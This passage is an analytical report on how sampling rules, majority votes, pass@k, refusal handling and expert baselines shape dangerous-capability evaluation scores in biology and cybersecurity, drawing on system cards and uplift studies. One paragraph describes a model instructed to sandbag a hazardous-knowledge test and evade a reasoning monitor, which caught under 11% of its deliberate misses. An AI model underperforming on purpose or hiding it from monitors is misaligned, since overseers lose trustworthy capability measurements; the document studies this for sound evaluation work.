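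Reliable answers at each step help a person misusing the model more than a long list of candidate answers does. If majority voting raised accuracy from 90% to 97% per step, the chance of getting a procedure with ten independent steps completely right would rise from 35% to 74%. This is a good reason to measure majority voting on laboratory questions, even though its measured gains on science questions have often been only a few percentage points.

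But laboratory advice usually comes as free text, and Stroebl and colleagues list such answers among the limits of voting. An evaluator could group answers by meaning before counting them, or use best-of-n, where a judge picks one of n answers. The judge should be no better at recognizing good advice than the person in the threat model, because an expert who knows the answer key would turn best-of-n into pass@n.

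### Factual questions

A person who asks a factual question often can't tell which answer is right. They can ask several times and see which answer comes up most often, so the majority-vote score matches what they could achieve without any expertise. Pass@1 matches what they would achieve by accepting the first reply.

If a person misusing the model can't tell which answers are correct, pass@k would overstate what they could achieve. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that a small Llama model, given 10,000 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, produced at least one correct answer for 98.44% of the problems. The paper also tested majority voting and reward models as ways to choose among the answers, and the method that improved most with more attempts chose a correct answer for only 41.41%. So for 57% of the problems, the model had produced a correct answer but the method chose a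 wrong one.

If a person can look up each candidate answer to a factual question in a reliable source, pass@k for a small k reflects what they could achieve better than a majority vote does. The model then mainly narrows the search, which may still matter if the fact is hard to find without knowing what to look for.

### The case for counting many attempts

Asking again takes little effort and no skill, so a test that allows only one attempt is realistic only for an unusually passive adversary. Wei and colleagues criticize most audits of leading models for ignoring the freedom that real adversaries have. OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds because of the same concern. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent also thought the real threat came from "a resourceful novice" willing to persist.

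*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in biology tests. Earlier studies mostly tested one response at a time, but a person can talk to several models for hours, work through problems with them and refine a plan. One response may therefore understate what a person could achieve, though Zhang and colleagues say it could also overstate it.

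A person without a checker can still take a majority vote, so the lack of a checker doesn't fully answer this argument. Comparing answers can also help. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* notes that people and models often find it much easier to spot an error when the wrong solution is next to a correct one. A novice who could not judge either answer alone might notice that one ignores a fact in the question.

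Repeated testing also guards against missing a capability altogether. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 runs on OpenAI's easier cyber range in July 2025. OpenAI repeated the test with 30 runs the following month, and ChatGPT agent succeeded once (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). One success in 30 gives an estimated pass@12 of 40%, up from zero in the earlier test. An attacker with a private copy of that network could have used the rare success.

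These arguments support making many attempts more strongly than they support reporting pass@k for every task, because a multiple-choice question, unlike a cyber range, doesn't show the person which attempt succeeded. Voting doesn't need that feedback, but if eight of ten answers agree on a mistake, a novice may well trust it more than they would have trusted a single reply. A score that overstates what a person could achieve can also lead to excessive caution, which McCaslin and colleagues want evaluations to help governments and outside experts avoid.

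### The case for single attempts

People ask a model again only if they have a reason to doubt its first answer. Experts can often tell when a reply is wrong and ask a more precise question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that novices may lack the knowledge to notice an error, judge how good an answer is, or decide what to ask next. The paper offers this as one explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results, not as an argument for pass@1 in particular.

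Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing between answers is a bigger problem than failing to ask for more of them. Their participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading models and the internet, and others only the internet. Among those with access to models, 83.1% tried to verify the models' answers, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

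As a result, the models often did better alone than with a person in charge. The table gives average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Internet only | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not listed | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | not listed | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) |
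| Humanity's Last Exam | not listed | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) |

On the molecular biology test, a single response from the best model was right nearly twice as often as the novices who had hours to work with such models. A pass@k score would have been even higher, and so further from what the novices achieved. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on academic subjects, where the novices beat every model and a single response's score therefore understated what they could do.

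Novices in the same study still gained a lot from using models. Zhang and colleagues report that access to models made them 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. The written tests relied on just ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, so the results may not hold for other novices.

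A person can match a model's pass@1 on average by copying its first answer every time, which takes no judgment. The novices scored lower than the models, but they could have matched them by trusting them more. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The novices' lower scores are therefore not a good reason to discount a pass@1 score on written questions.

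A person can't reach the pass@k score in the same way. They might ask another model to judge the answers, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. It also reports that a stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass a fixed check. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of a weak model's accepted answers are wrong, because a strong model's mistakes may be more convincing but it makes fewer of them. Evaluators therefore can't measure a checker's error rate on one model and assume it will hold for the next.

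### How far test scores carried into a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together modeled a workflow for producing a virus. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

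Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of those without (6.6%), so the difference means little. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

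Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with models than without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

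The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on VCT and ProtocolQA. One model, o3, answered 42% of VCT correctly in SecureBio's tests, compared with about 23% for human experts. Those scores were averages over single attempts, so generous scoring doesn't explain why the models made no detectable difference to whether participants completed the core sequence. VCT tests written advice on a described problem, while the participants also had to work out what to ask and then carry out the answer by hand.

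The participants also had many chances to ask again. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the trial, and everyone could repeat the laboratory tasks as often as time allowed. Heavier users did not do detectably better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze. In molecular cloning, another of the core tasks, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Their quick answers helped participants place their first orders sooner than those without models, but the share of correct orders was similar in both groups. Participants couldn't reliably tell which of the models' answers were right.

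The trial is weak evidence about current risk. Its participants used models from mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. They had four hours of training in using the models and no specially built tools. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the cloning. The trial is better evidence that a score on written questions, however evaluators calculate it, doesn't measure a novice's chance of succeeding in a laboratory.

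### When one request contains several attempts

Some products now run several lines of reasoning for one request, but the argument over single attempts assumes that each request produces only one. In ChatGPT, OpenAI offered gpt-5-thinking in a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses "parallel test time compute". This generally means running several computations at once and using them to produce one answer, for example by taking a vote, ranking the results or combining them into a new reply.

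OpenAI did not rerun its general safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, the setting of gpt-5-thinking that uses parallel computation, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good guide. It did run the biology evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, because parallel computation can raise some scores and OpenAI thought the model was already close to its High threshold. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability in biology and chemistry to the model in both settings.

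If a product makes several hidden attempts at each request, a single request may be closer to best-of-n or a majority vote than to one attempt by the underlying model. Suppose the product makes eight attempts and always recognizes a correct one. If the underlying model succeeds 5% of the time, the product succeeds 34% of the time. Pass@12 is 46% for the model but 99.3% for the product, because 12 requests to the product contain 96 attempts. If the product took a majority vote instead, it would do worse than the model alone on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

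A "single attempt" can mean one request or one run of the underlying model. For a novice using a commercial product, the request is the natural unit, because that is what the person pays for and sees. For someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware, counting runs makes more sense, because that person decides how many to make and how to combine them. If a product runs a model several times in parallel for each request, the gap between its pass@1 and an ordinary model's reflects the extra computation as well as any difference in ability.

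Some products now run several attempts in parallel and return one answer, which weakens part of the case for scoring single attempts. A novice who wouldn't think to ask ten times, or couldn't reconcile ten conflicting answers, can get the product to do both with one request. How much this helps depends on how well the product selects or combines the answers. If all the hidden attempts share a mistake, the novice will still receive a confident wrong answer.

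## How should scores be compared with expert baselines and risk thresholds?

Developers often set the threshold for a biology test by giving the same questions to human experts. The experts' score also depends on how evaluators combine the answers. Evaluators can score each expert separately and report the average, the median or a percentile. Alternatively, they can grade only the experts' most common answer to each item. This majority vote among experts gives a consensus expert baseline, which can set a much higher threshold than individual scores do.

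### Individual experts and pooled experts

OpenAI has published three baselines for its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting test. The median expert scored 57%, according to the system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and the consensus score, which is the indicative threshold, was 80%, according to the ChatGPT agent system card.

The experts' pooled answers therefore scored 23 points above the median expert. A gain of that size is plausible for people. Five experts who are each right 57% of the time, err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three options would score about 77% by voting. A vote among ten experts uses the same formula as a vote over ten attempts by a model, but the experts have more to gain because their experience differs. Voting did not help gpt-oss on this test.

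Whether a model appears to outperform experts can depend on the choice of baseline. In July 2025, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the expert consensus. The same scores could be reported as showing that the models outperform most PhD-level experts or that they still fall short of experts.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 69% under consensus@10, which falls between the two baselines, assuming the questions had not changed. Comparing that score with the 80th-percentile expert's 63% gives the model ten answers per question and the expert one. If voting had added ten points, GPT-4o's single-attempt score would have been 59%, below that expert's. The consensus baseline also comes from voting, and GPT-4o trails it by 11 points. Comparing a single model attempt with the pooled experts favors the experts instead, making the model look weaker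 than it would against any one of them.

An individual expert baseline suits OpenAI's High level in biology better than a consensus baseline does. That level concerns help for novices, and a novice with a model as good as one strong expert has already gained a lot. A developer that waits for a model to match a whole panel will respond later. The consensus baseline does smooth out individual experts' mistakes and gaps in knowledge, so it depends less on who happened to take the test.

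For VCT, OpenAI compares models with individual experts. The average score among 36 virology experts was 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. OpenAI gives no pooled score for the experts, so a model that passes the 31% threshold has scored higher than most individual virologists but not necessarily higher than a team of them would.

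Thresholds from different years may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio with an average human score of 40%, nearly twice the average on the current set of 322. More lenient scoring of partly correct selections could explain the gap, though OpenAI does not give a reason. A model that scored 45% would be slightly above the average human on the older set and far above the 80th percentile on the newer one.

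### Which experts scored 54% on ProtocolQA?

OpenAI has described its 54% baseline for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA in two ways. In the 2025 cards for ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss, OpenAI called it the consensus expert baseline and gave 42% as the median. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the same 54% the 80th-percentile expert performance. All three cards describe 108 questions and 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience, so a new group of experts does not seem to explain the change. The Astra card's description of the test does not mention the change.

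The later label is more likely to be right. A vote on free-text answers would require grouping them by meaning, and none of the cards describes that step. The scores are also weak evidence for a percentile. The 54% is 12 points above the median, which is closer to the gap for the 80th percentile on the tacit-knowledge test (six points) than to the gap for the consensus (23 points). OpenAI also uses the 80th percentile for TroubleshootingBench, its other open-ended test of laboratory skills. The 2025 label could still have been correct, and someone could have changed it by mistake to match the other tests.

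Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, which is below the 54% threshold under either label. If 54% is the scientists' 80th percentile, Astra did worse than the best fifth of them. If it is their pooled score, Astra did worse than the panel, but that doesn't show how many individual scientists it beat. The 42% median is more informative here than "below threshold" because it shows that Astra did about as well as a typical PhD scientist on these questions.

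### How many attempts are behind Astra's scores?

The table gives OpenAI's results for Astra on its four tests of laboratory skills. The "Score" column counts refusals as failures, and the refusal-adjusted column counts them as successes. The column between them is calculated from those two and leaves refusals out.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Refusals left out | Refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
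| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

The card's text does not state how many attempts OpenAI made at each question on these tests, or whether it averaged them or took a vote. If OpenAI marked every attempt right or wrong and made the same number at each question, the scores rule out some possibilities. On VCT, 55.78% of 322 questions is 179.6, which is not a whole number, so the score can't come from one attempt or one graded vote per question. The smallest number that fits is five attempts per question, with 898 successes out of 1,610. Five also fits the refusal-adjusted score. By the same reasoning, the ProtocolQA score requires at least three attempts per question and the TroubleshootingBench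 score at least seven.

These three scores are therefore probably pass@1, averaged over several attempts. A pass@k estimate from more than k attempts could also produce a fraction, but OpenAI does not describe the scores that way.

The tacit-knowledge scores are exactly 38 and 54 out of 60. Scoring one attempt or one majority vote per question would always give whole numbers. Averaging five attempts per question would make both scores whole only about once in 25 times, so one attempt or one majority vote is more likely.

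If 63.33% is a single-attempt score, it is most comparable to an individual human's score. Astra matched the 80th-percentile expert's 63% even with every refusal marked wrong, but scored 17 points below the consensus.

### How refusals change each score

The refusal adjustment on the tacit-knowledge test covers 16 questions that Astra declined or answered only in part. Astra would have needed to get ten of them right to reach 80%. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so ten seems well within reach if the refused questions were no harder than the rest, but these scores don't show whether they were. On the other three tests, Astra falls on the same side of the threshold however refusals are treated.

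SecureBio leaves refusals out of the score. OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured 57.8% on VCT this way for a pre-release version of Astra, compared with the 60.2% that follows from OpenAI's own figures. This method works well when there are few refusals, but when there are many, the score covers only the questions the model answered. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test.

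Refusals also affect majority voting and pass@k differently. For example, a model might refuse a question in 50% of its attempts, answer correctly in 35%, and give the same wrong answer in 15%.

| Score | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| Pass@10 | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Vote with many attempts | tends to 0% | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

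Of the scores, the majority vote is the most sensitive to how evaluators handle refusals. If they count a refusal as an answer, refusal wins the vote, and whether the model gets credit depends on how they grade that result. If they discard refusals before counting, the correct answer wins easily. A reader therefore needs to know which rule the evaluators used before comparing a majority vote with a risk threshold.

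Pass@10 is high in every column because one correct answer is enough, even if every other attempt is a refusal. Pass@10 doesn't raise the score on a question that the model refuses every time.

Combining pass@k with refusal adjustment, which counts refusals as successes, can greatly overstate a model's capability. A model that never answers a question correctly but refuses 10% of the time has a refusal-adjusted pass@1 of 10%. Its refusal-adjusted pass@12 is 72%, because a single refusal in 12 attempts counts as a success. The adjustment gives a cautious upper bound for one attempt, but the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful as k grows.

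It is not always clear whether a run counts as a refusal. In a set of protein-design tasks for AI agents, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 said it would not help in some runs but then gave part or all of the solution. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores exclude those runs, even the successful ones, so excluding refusals can lower a score as well as raise it.

Developers can avoid these problems by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent on VCT and ProtocolQA. For Astra, OpenAI reports helpful-only results on the tests for the Critical level, but refusal-adjusted scores from the ordinary model on the four tests in the first table. A helpful-only score on the tacit-knowledge test would replace the range from 63% to 90% with a measurement, though the extra training might also change what the model can do.

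### Variation between attempts and between questions

Chance affects a score in two ways. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and the test may happen to contain questions that suit it. Extra attempts reduce only the first effect. For a test with N questions and m attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/m) / N

V is the variance of the model's true success rate from one question to another. W is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over all the questions. The two always add up to s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. With one attempt per question, the 95% margin is therefore about

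1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / N)

This gives ±12 points for 63% on 60 questions, ±5 points for 56% on 322, and ±9 points for 41% on ProtocolQA's 108. More attempts per question can only narrow these margins. If V and W were equal on VCT, ten attempts per question would reduce the margin from 5.4 to 4.0 points, but an unlimited number would reduce it only to 3.8. If the model got each question either always right or always wrong, extra attempts would not narrow the margin.

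On VCT, Astra scores 25 points above the threshold, so the margin of error doesn't change the verdict. The tacit-knowledge score is less certain, because its margin of error runs from 51% to 76%, which includes both the median expert and the 80th percentile. The Wilson interval, which works better near 100%, puts the refusal-adjusted score of 90% between about 80% and 95%, so the lower end only just reaches the threshold. On ProtocolQA, the upper end of the range for the refusal-adjusted score is about 55%, slightly above the 54% threshold.

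Some published margins are much smaller than these. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the 322 VCT questions at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. SecureBio does not define the ± 0.3%, but it probably describes how much the average varies when the model retakes the same test. It can't include the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, which would add as much as 5.5 points either way.

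Such a small interval would suggest that GPT-5.5 was very consistent. If ±0.3 is one standard error over ten runs, then p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a question, averaged only about 0.03 across the questions. A model that got each question right either 97% or 3% of the time would produce that figure. Majority voting would change such a model's score very little.

Which interval to use depends on the claim. SecureBio's interval is suitable for predicting what GPT-5.5 would score if it repeated this test. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about the model's skill in virology troubleshooting, because the 322 questions are then a sample of the many that someone could have written.

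Comparing two models on the same questions falls between these cases, because a hard question is usually hard for both. SecureBio's scores for Astra and GPT-5.5 differ by 5.8 points, or about 19 questions. If Astra got 40 questions right that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 got 21 right that Astra missed, the margin on the difference would be about ±4.7 points. If Astra got 19 more questions right and missed none that GPT-5.5 got right, the margin would be ±2.6 points. Evaluators can calculate this margin only if they keep the results for each question, and the questions Astra refused would complicate the calculation.

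OpenAI acknowledges that its own error margins for pass@1 can also be too narrow on small tests. It calculates them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the attempts already made at each problem and so misses some of the variation between problems. The margins are most likely to be too narrow when a problem has few attempts and a success rate near 0% or 100%.

With one attempt per question, this method would give a score of 38 out of 60 a margin of zero, because every new draw picks the same attempt again. It also shows no variation when a question has four successes in four attempts, although a model with a 50% success rate would produce that result about 6% of the time. Drawing a new set of questions as well as attempts would restore the missing variation.

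Thresholds also have margins of error, because few experts take these tests. OpenAI based the TroubleshootingBench threshold on 12 people. A random group of 12 experts has a 7% chance of including nobody above the profession's true 80th percentile. The consensus score of 80% on the tacit-knowledge test comes from the same 60 questions as Astra's score and, taken alone, has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

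Short tests can also make the best experts look better than they are. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions. If every virologist had the same true success rate of 22.1% and answered 20 questions, luck alone would put the 80th percentile at about 30%, close to OpenAI's VCT threshold of 31%. On World-Class Biology, the one expert whose score beat GPT-5.5's score on the full set had answered only two questions.

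An expert percentile also stops measuring improvement once a model outscores every expert. GPT-5.5 scored higher on VCT than every expert who took it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it, so Astra's higher score is still at the 100th percentile.

### Can evaluators predict pass@k for more attempts than they made?

An attacker may be able to make 1,000 attempts on a task when an evaluator has made only 16. Extending the pass@k curve to 1,000 attempts, instead of running them, can give an estimate that is far off, because the score at large k depends on tasks that the model almost never solves, and 16 attempts provide little information about those. If the model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, it would fail all 16 attempts 98% of the time, so the task would usually look impossible. Over 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once.

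*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that adding tasks cannot make up for too few attempts per task. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k in the success rate p. With n attempts per task, the results determine the average across tasks of any polynomial in p up to degree n, which covers pass@k up to k = n. Adding tasks makes those averages more precise, but for every k above n, two models can have exactly the same expected results over n attempts and different pass@k scores.

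Two models can have the same results with three attempts per task but different pass@k scores at higher k. For example, model A's success rates could be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, while model B has a 21.1% success rate on half the tasks and 78.9% on the other half. With three attempts per task, both models would have no successes on a quarter of the tasks, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and three on a quarter, so adding more tasks would not distinguish them. But pass@10 is 90.9% for A and 95.3% for B, and at k = 100 A still fails on 1% of the tasks while B solves practically all of them.

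Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem using public data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which include 10,000 attempts at each problem. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones and calculated every value of pass@1000 that would be consistent with 16 or 64 attempts per problem, even if there were unlimited problems of the same kind. They report failure rates, which the table converts to pass@1000.

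| Problems and model | Pass@1000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to 100.0% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

For the larger model on MATH, the highest failure rate consistent with the results of 16 attempts is more than 2,600 times the lowest. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the ratio is 1.5, but the range for pass@1000 is 27 percentage points wide and would include a threshold of 40%.

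The narrow ranges for 64 attempts do not show that 64 is enough in general. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks in a constructed example, the relative width of the range at 64 attempts changed by a factor of more than 10^16. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from having only 100 or 150 problems.

Evaluators can calculate a rougher range without any special software. If the true pass@n is known and the attempts are independent, pass@k for a larger k lies between

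pass@n and 1 − (1 − pass@n)^(k/n)

With a pass@16 of 60%, pass@160 could be anywhere from 60% to 99.99%. It would be 60% if the model will never solve any of the remaining tasks, and 99.99% if all the tasks are equally hard.

A single-number forecast has to assume something about the tasks that the model has not yet solved. The usual method fits a power law to pass@k at small k and extends it to larger k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested this method against the results of 10,000 attempts per problem and found that it often predicted success rates above 100%. One flaw is that the points on the curve are not independent, because evaluators calculate them all from the same attempts. Another is that the pattern at small k may not hold at larger k. For example, if the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1, the first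 term dominates at small k. A power law through the values at k = 1 and k = 16 then predicts a failure rate of 0.12% at k = 1,000, but the true rate is 0.59%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and spend more of their attempts on the hardest problems, which determine scores at large k. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. But they acknowledge that the real success rates may not follow a beta distribution, in which case the forecast can stay wrong however many attempts they make.

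Singh and Singh found a case of this on GSM8K. Llama 3 70B solved one of the 127 problems in only 0.13% of its attempts, and every other problem in more than 20%. A smooth curve fitted to 64 attempts per problem could not represent that outlier, and its forecast of the failure rate at k = 1,000 was about 200 times too low. On MATH, the same method predicted failure rates 33% to 43% too high. The MATH error would be more worrying in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the forecast understated how often an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed.

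## What do developers' frameworks and model reports say about sampling?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of risk and explains who decides whether a model has reached them. It does not specify how many attempts an evaluator should make or how to combine the results. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes two kinds of testing that OpenAI plans to use: cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". The commentary also notes that the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals". Any such details appear in the reports on individual models.

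The framework's general principle is that any one round of testing gives a lower bound on capability, which favors generous scoring. But the principle doesn't specify which scoring rules count as generous, and a rule that suits a hacking task may mostly reward guessing on a four-option biology test.

OpenAI's framework lists several "Research Categories", including nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). OpenAI says it is still developing its threat models and elicitation techniques for these areas.

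OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The changes listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, safeguards and training, not the scoring of tests. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. That document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, so any new rule on scoring could also affect what OpenAI tells regulators.

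### Upper bounds and lower bounds

OpenAI's system card for two updated ChatGPT models, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), describes the same test results as both an upper bound and a lower bound. In the introduction, OpenAI says it tests the models at "maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound of capabilities". Later it calls the results "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model might draw out more.

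Both statements can be true because they refer to different limits. Paying ChatGPT users can choose how much effort the model puts into a reply, and the highest setting probably gives the best score they can expect from one request. An attacker who builds better tools around the model may get better results. By contrast, OpenAI runs ordinary safety tests, such as whether the model produces disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way.

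Neither statement covers the number of attempts. A single-attempt score at maximum effort is an upper bound only for someone who tries once.

In the Astra card, OpenAI uses "upper bound" in another sense, for scores that count refusals as successes. Such a score is the highest the model could have achieved on that test if it had answered every question. The model might do better with better tools, so the score can overstate its performance on the test while underestimating the threat.

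More attempts also wouldn't correct for a model that held back on purpose, because averaging more of its answers would only give a more precise estimate of an artificially low score. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can underperform on purpose but not that it tends to do so without being told.

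### What seven developers disclosed in 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, recorded what seven developers had disclosed about tools and "parallel test-time compute" in their dangerous-capability tests. Parallel test-time compute here covers scores that use several attempts at each item. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had described any.

The record lists consensus@32 for OpenAI on multiple-choice biology questions, pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks, and often pass@1 on tests of whether a model can improve AI systems. It lists pass@30 for Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks and pass@5 on long-form virology. Google DeepMind and Meta had not mentioned any such methods. The Institute found no reported tests from xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

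OpenAI's and Anthropic's capture-the-flag scores from this period would not be comparable even if the tasks were the same, because they are based on different numbers of attempts. A model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%.

Anthropic's virology entry is harder to interpret because a long answer about virology can be partly right, whereas a capture-the-flag attempt either recovers the flag or doesn't. Pass@5 therefore depends on which grade counts as a pass, and the Institute's short entry does not give that grade. The term might also mean the best grade among five answers. Either way, the score applies only to a person who can pick out the good answer from five long ones, which a novice may not be able to do.

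### How OpenAI's scores changed

The table draws on the Institute's record and on the scores OpenAI describes in its own reports. The rows for o3, o4-mini and Anthropic come from the Institute. A combined score grades each item on several attempts, either by taking a vote or by crediting the best attempt.

| Report | Evaluation | Score | Attempts per item | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tacit knowledge | Consensus@10 | 10 | Combined |
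| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Multiple-choice biology | Consensus@32 | At least 32 | Combined |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Capture the flag | Pass@12 | At least 12 | Combined |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Capture the flag | Pass@30 | At least 30 | Combined |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Long-form virology | Pass@5 | At least 5 | Combined |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Capture the flag | Pass@12 | 16 | Combined |
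| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | CVE-Bench | Pass@1 | 3 | Single attempt |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Cyber ranges | Any success | 16 | Combined |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Capture the flag; four laboratory tests | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ExploitBench | Progress across all attempts | 5 | Combined |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four laboratory tests | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | Unclear |

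The card for o3 and o4-mini was the first that OpenAI released under the 2025 version of its framework. In it, OpenAI used majority votes for multiple-choice biology and pass@12 for hacking, so the framework did not introduce one scoring method for all tests. The division is sensible because a person can use the flag to identify a correct hacking attempt but has no such check for the biology answers. In the text of its two 2026 cards, OpenAI does not give both a single-attempt and a combined score for any test in the table.

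OpenAI explains its choice of score most fully for CVE-Bench, in which the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks three times each and reported pass@1, because it wanted to know whether the model could consistently find flaws that OpenAI's security experts consider relatively easy to find. A consistent model costs less per success and, on a monitored network, is more likely to escape systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

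GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the High threshold on CVE-Bench, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored below it. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, chance alone gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 8 points if every task is equally hard for the model, and about 13 points if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

OpenAI applied a much more lenient rule on its cyber ranges. It ran 16 attempts at each simulated network and recorded a pass if any succeeded, so one success counts the same as 16. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of 13 scenarios. The August version of Sol passed 10 of the 12 for which OpenAI gives a result.

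The two models differed on only one of those 12, a scenario that involves getting past a firewall. GPT-5.3 Codex passed it, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed, and both August models failed. Luck alone could explain this pattern, though the models may really have differed in skill. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would pass a 16-attempt test 56% of the time, so two such models would get different results about half the time.

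Another scenario temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defenses at once, but one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

### Working out the missing methods

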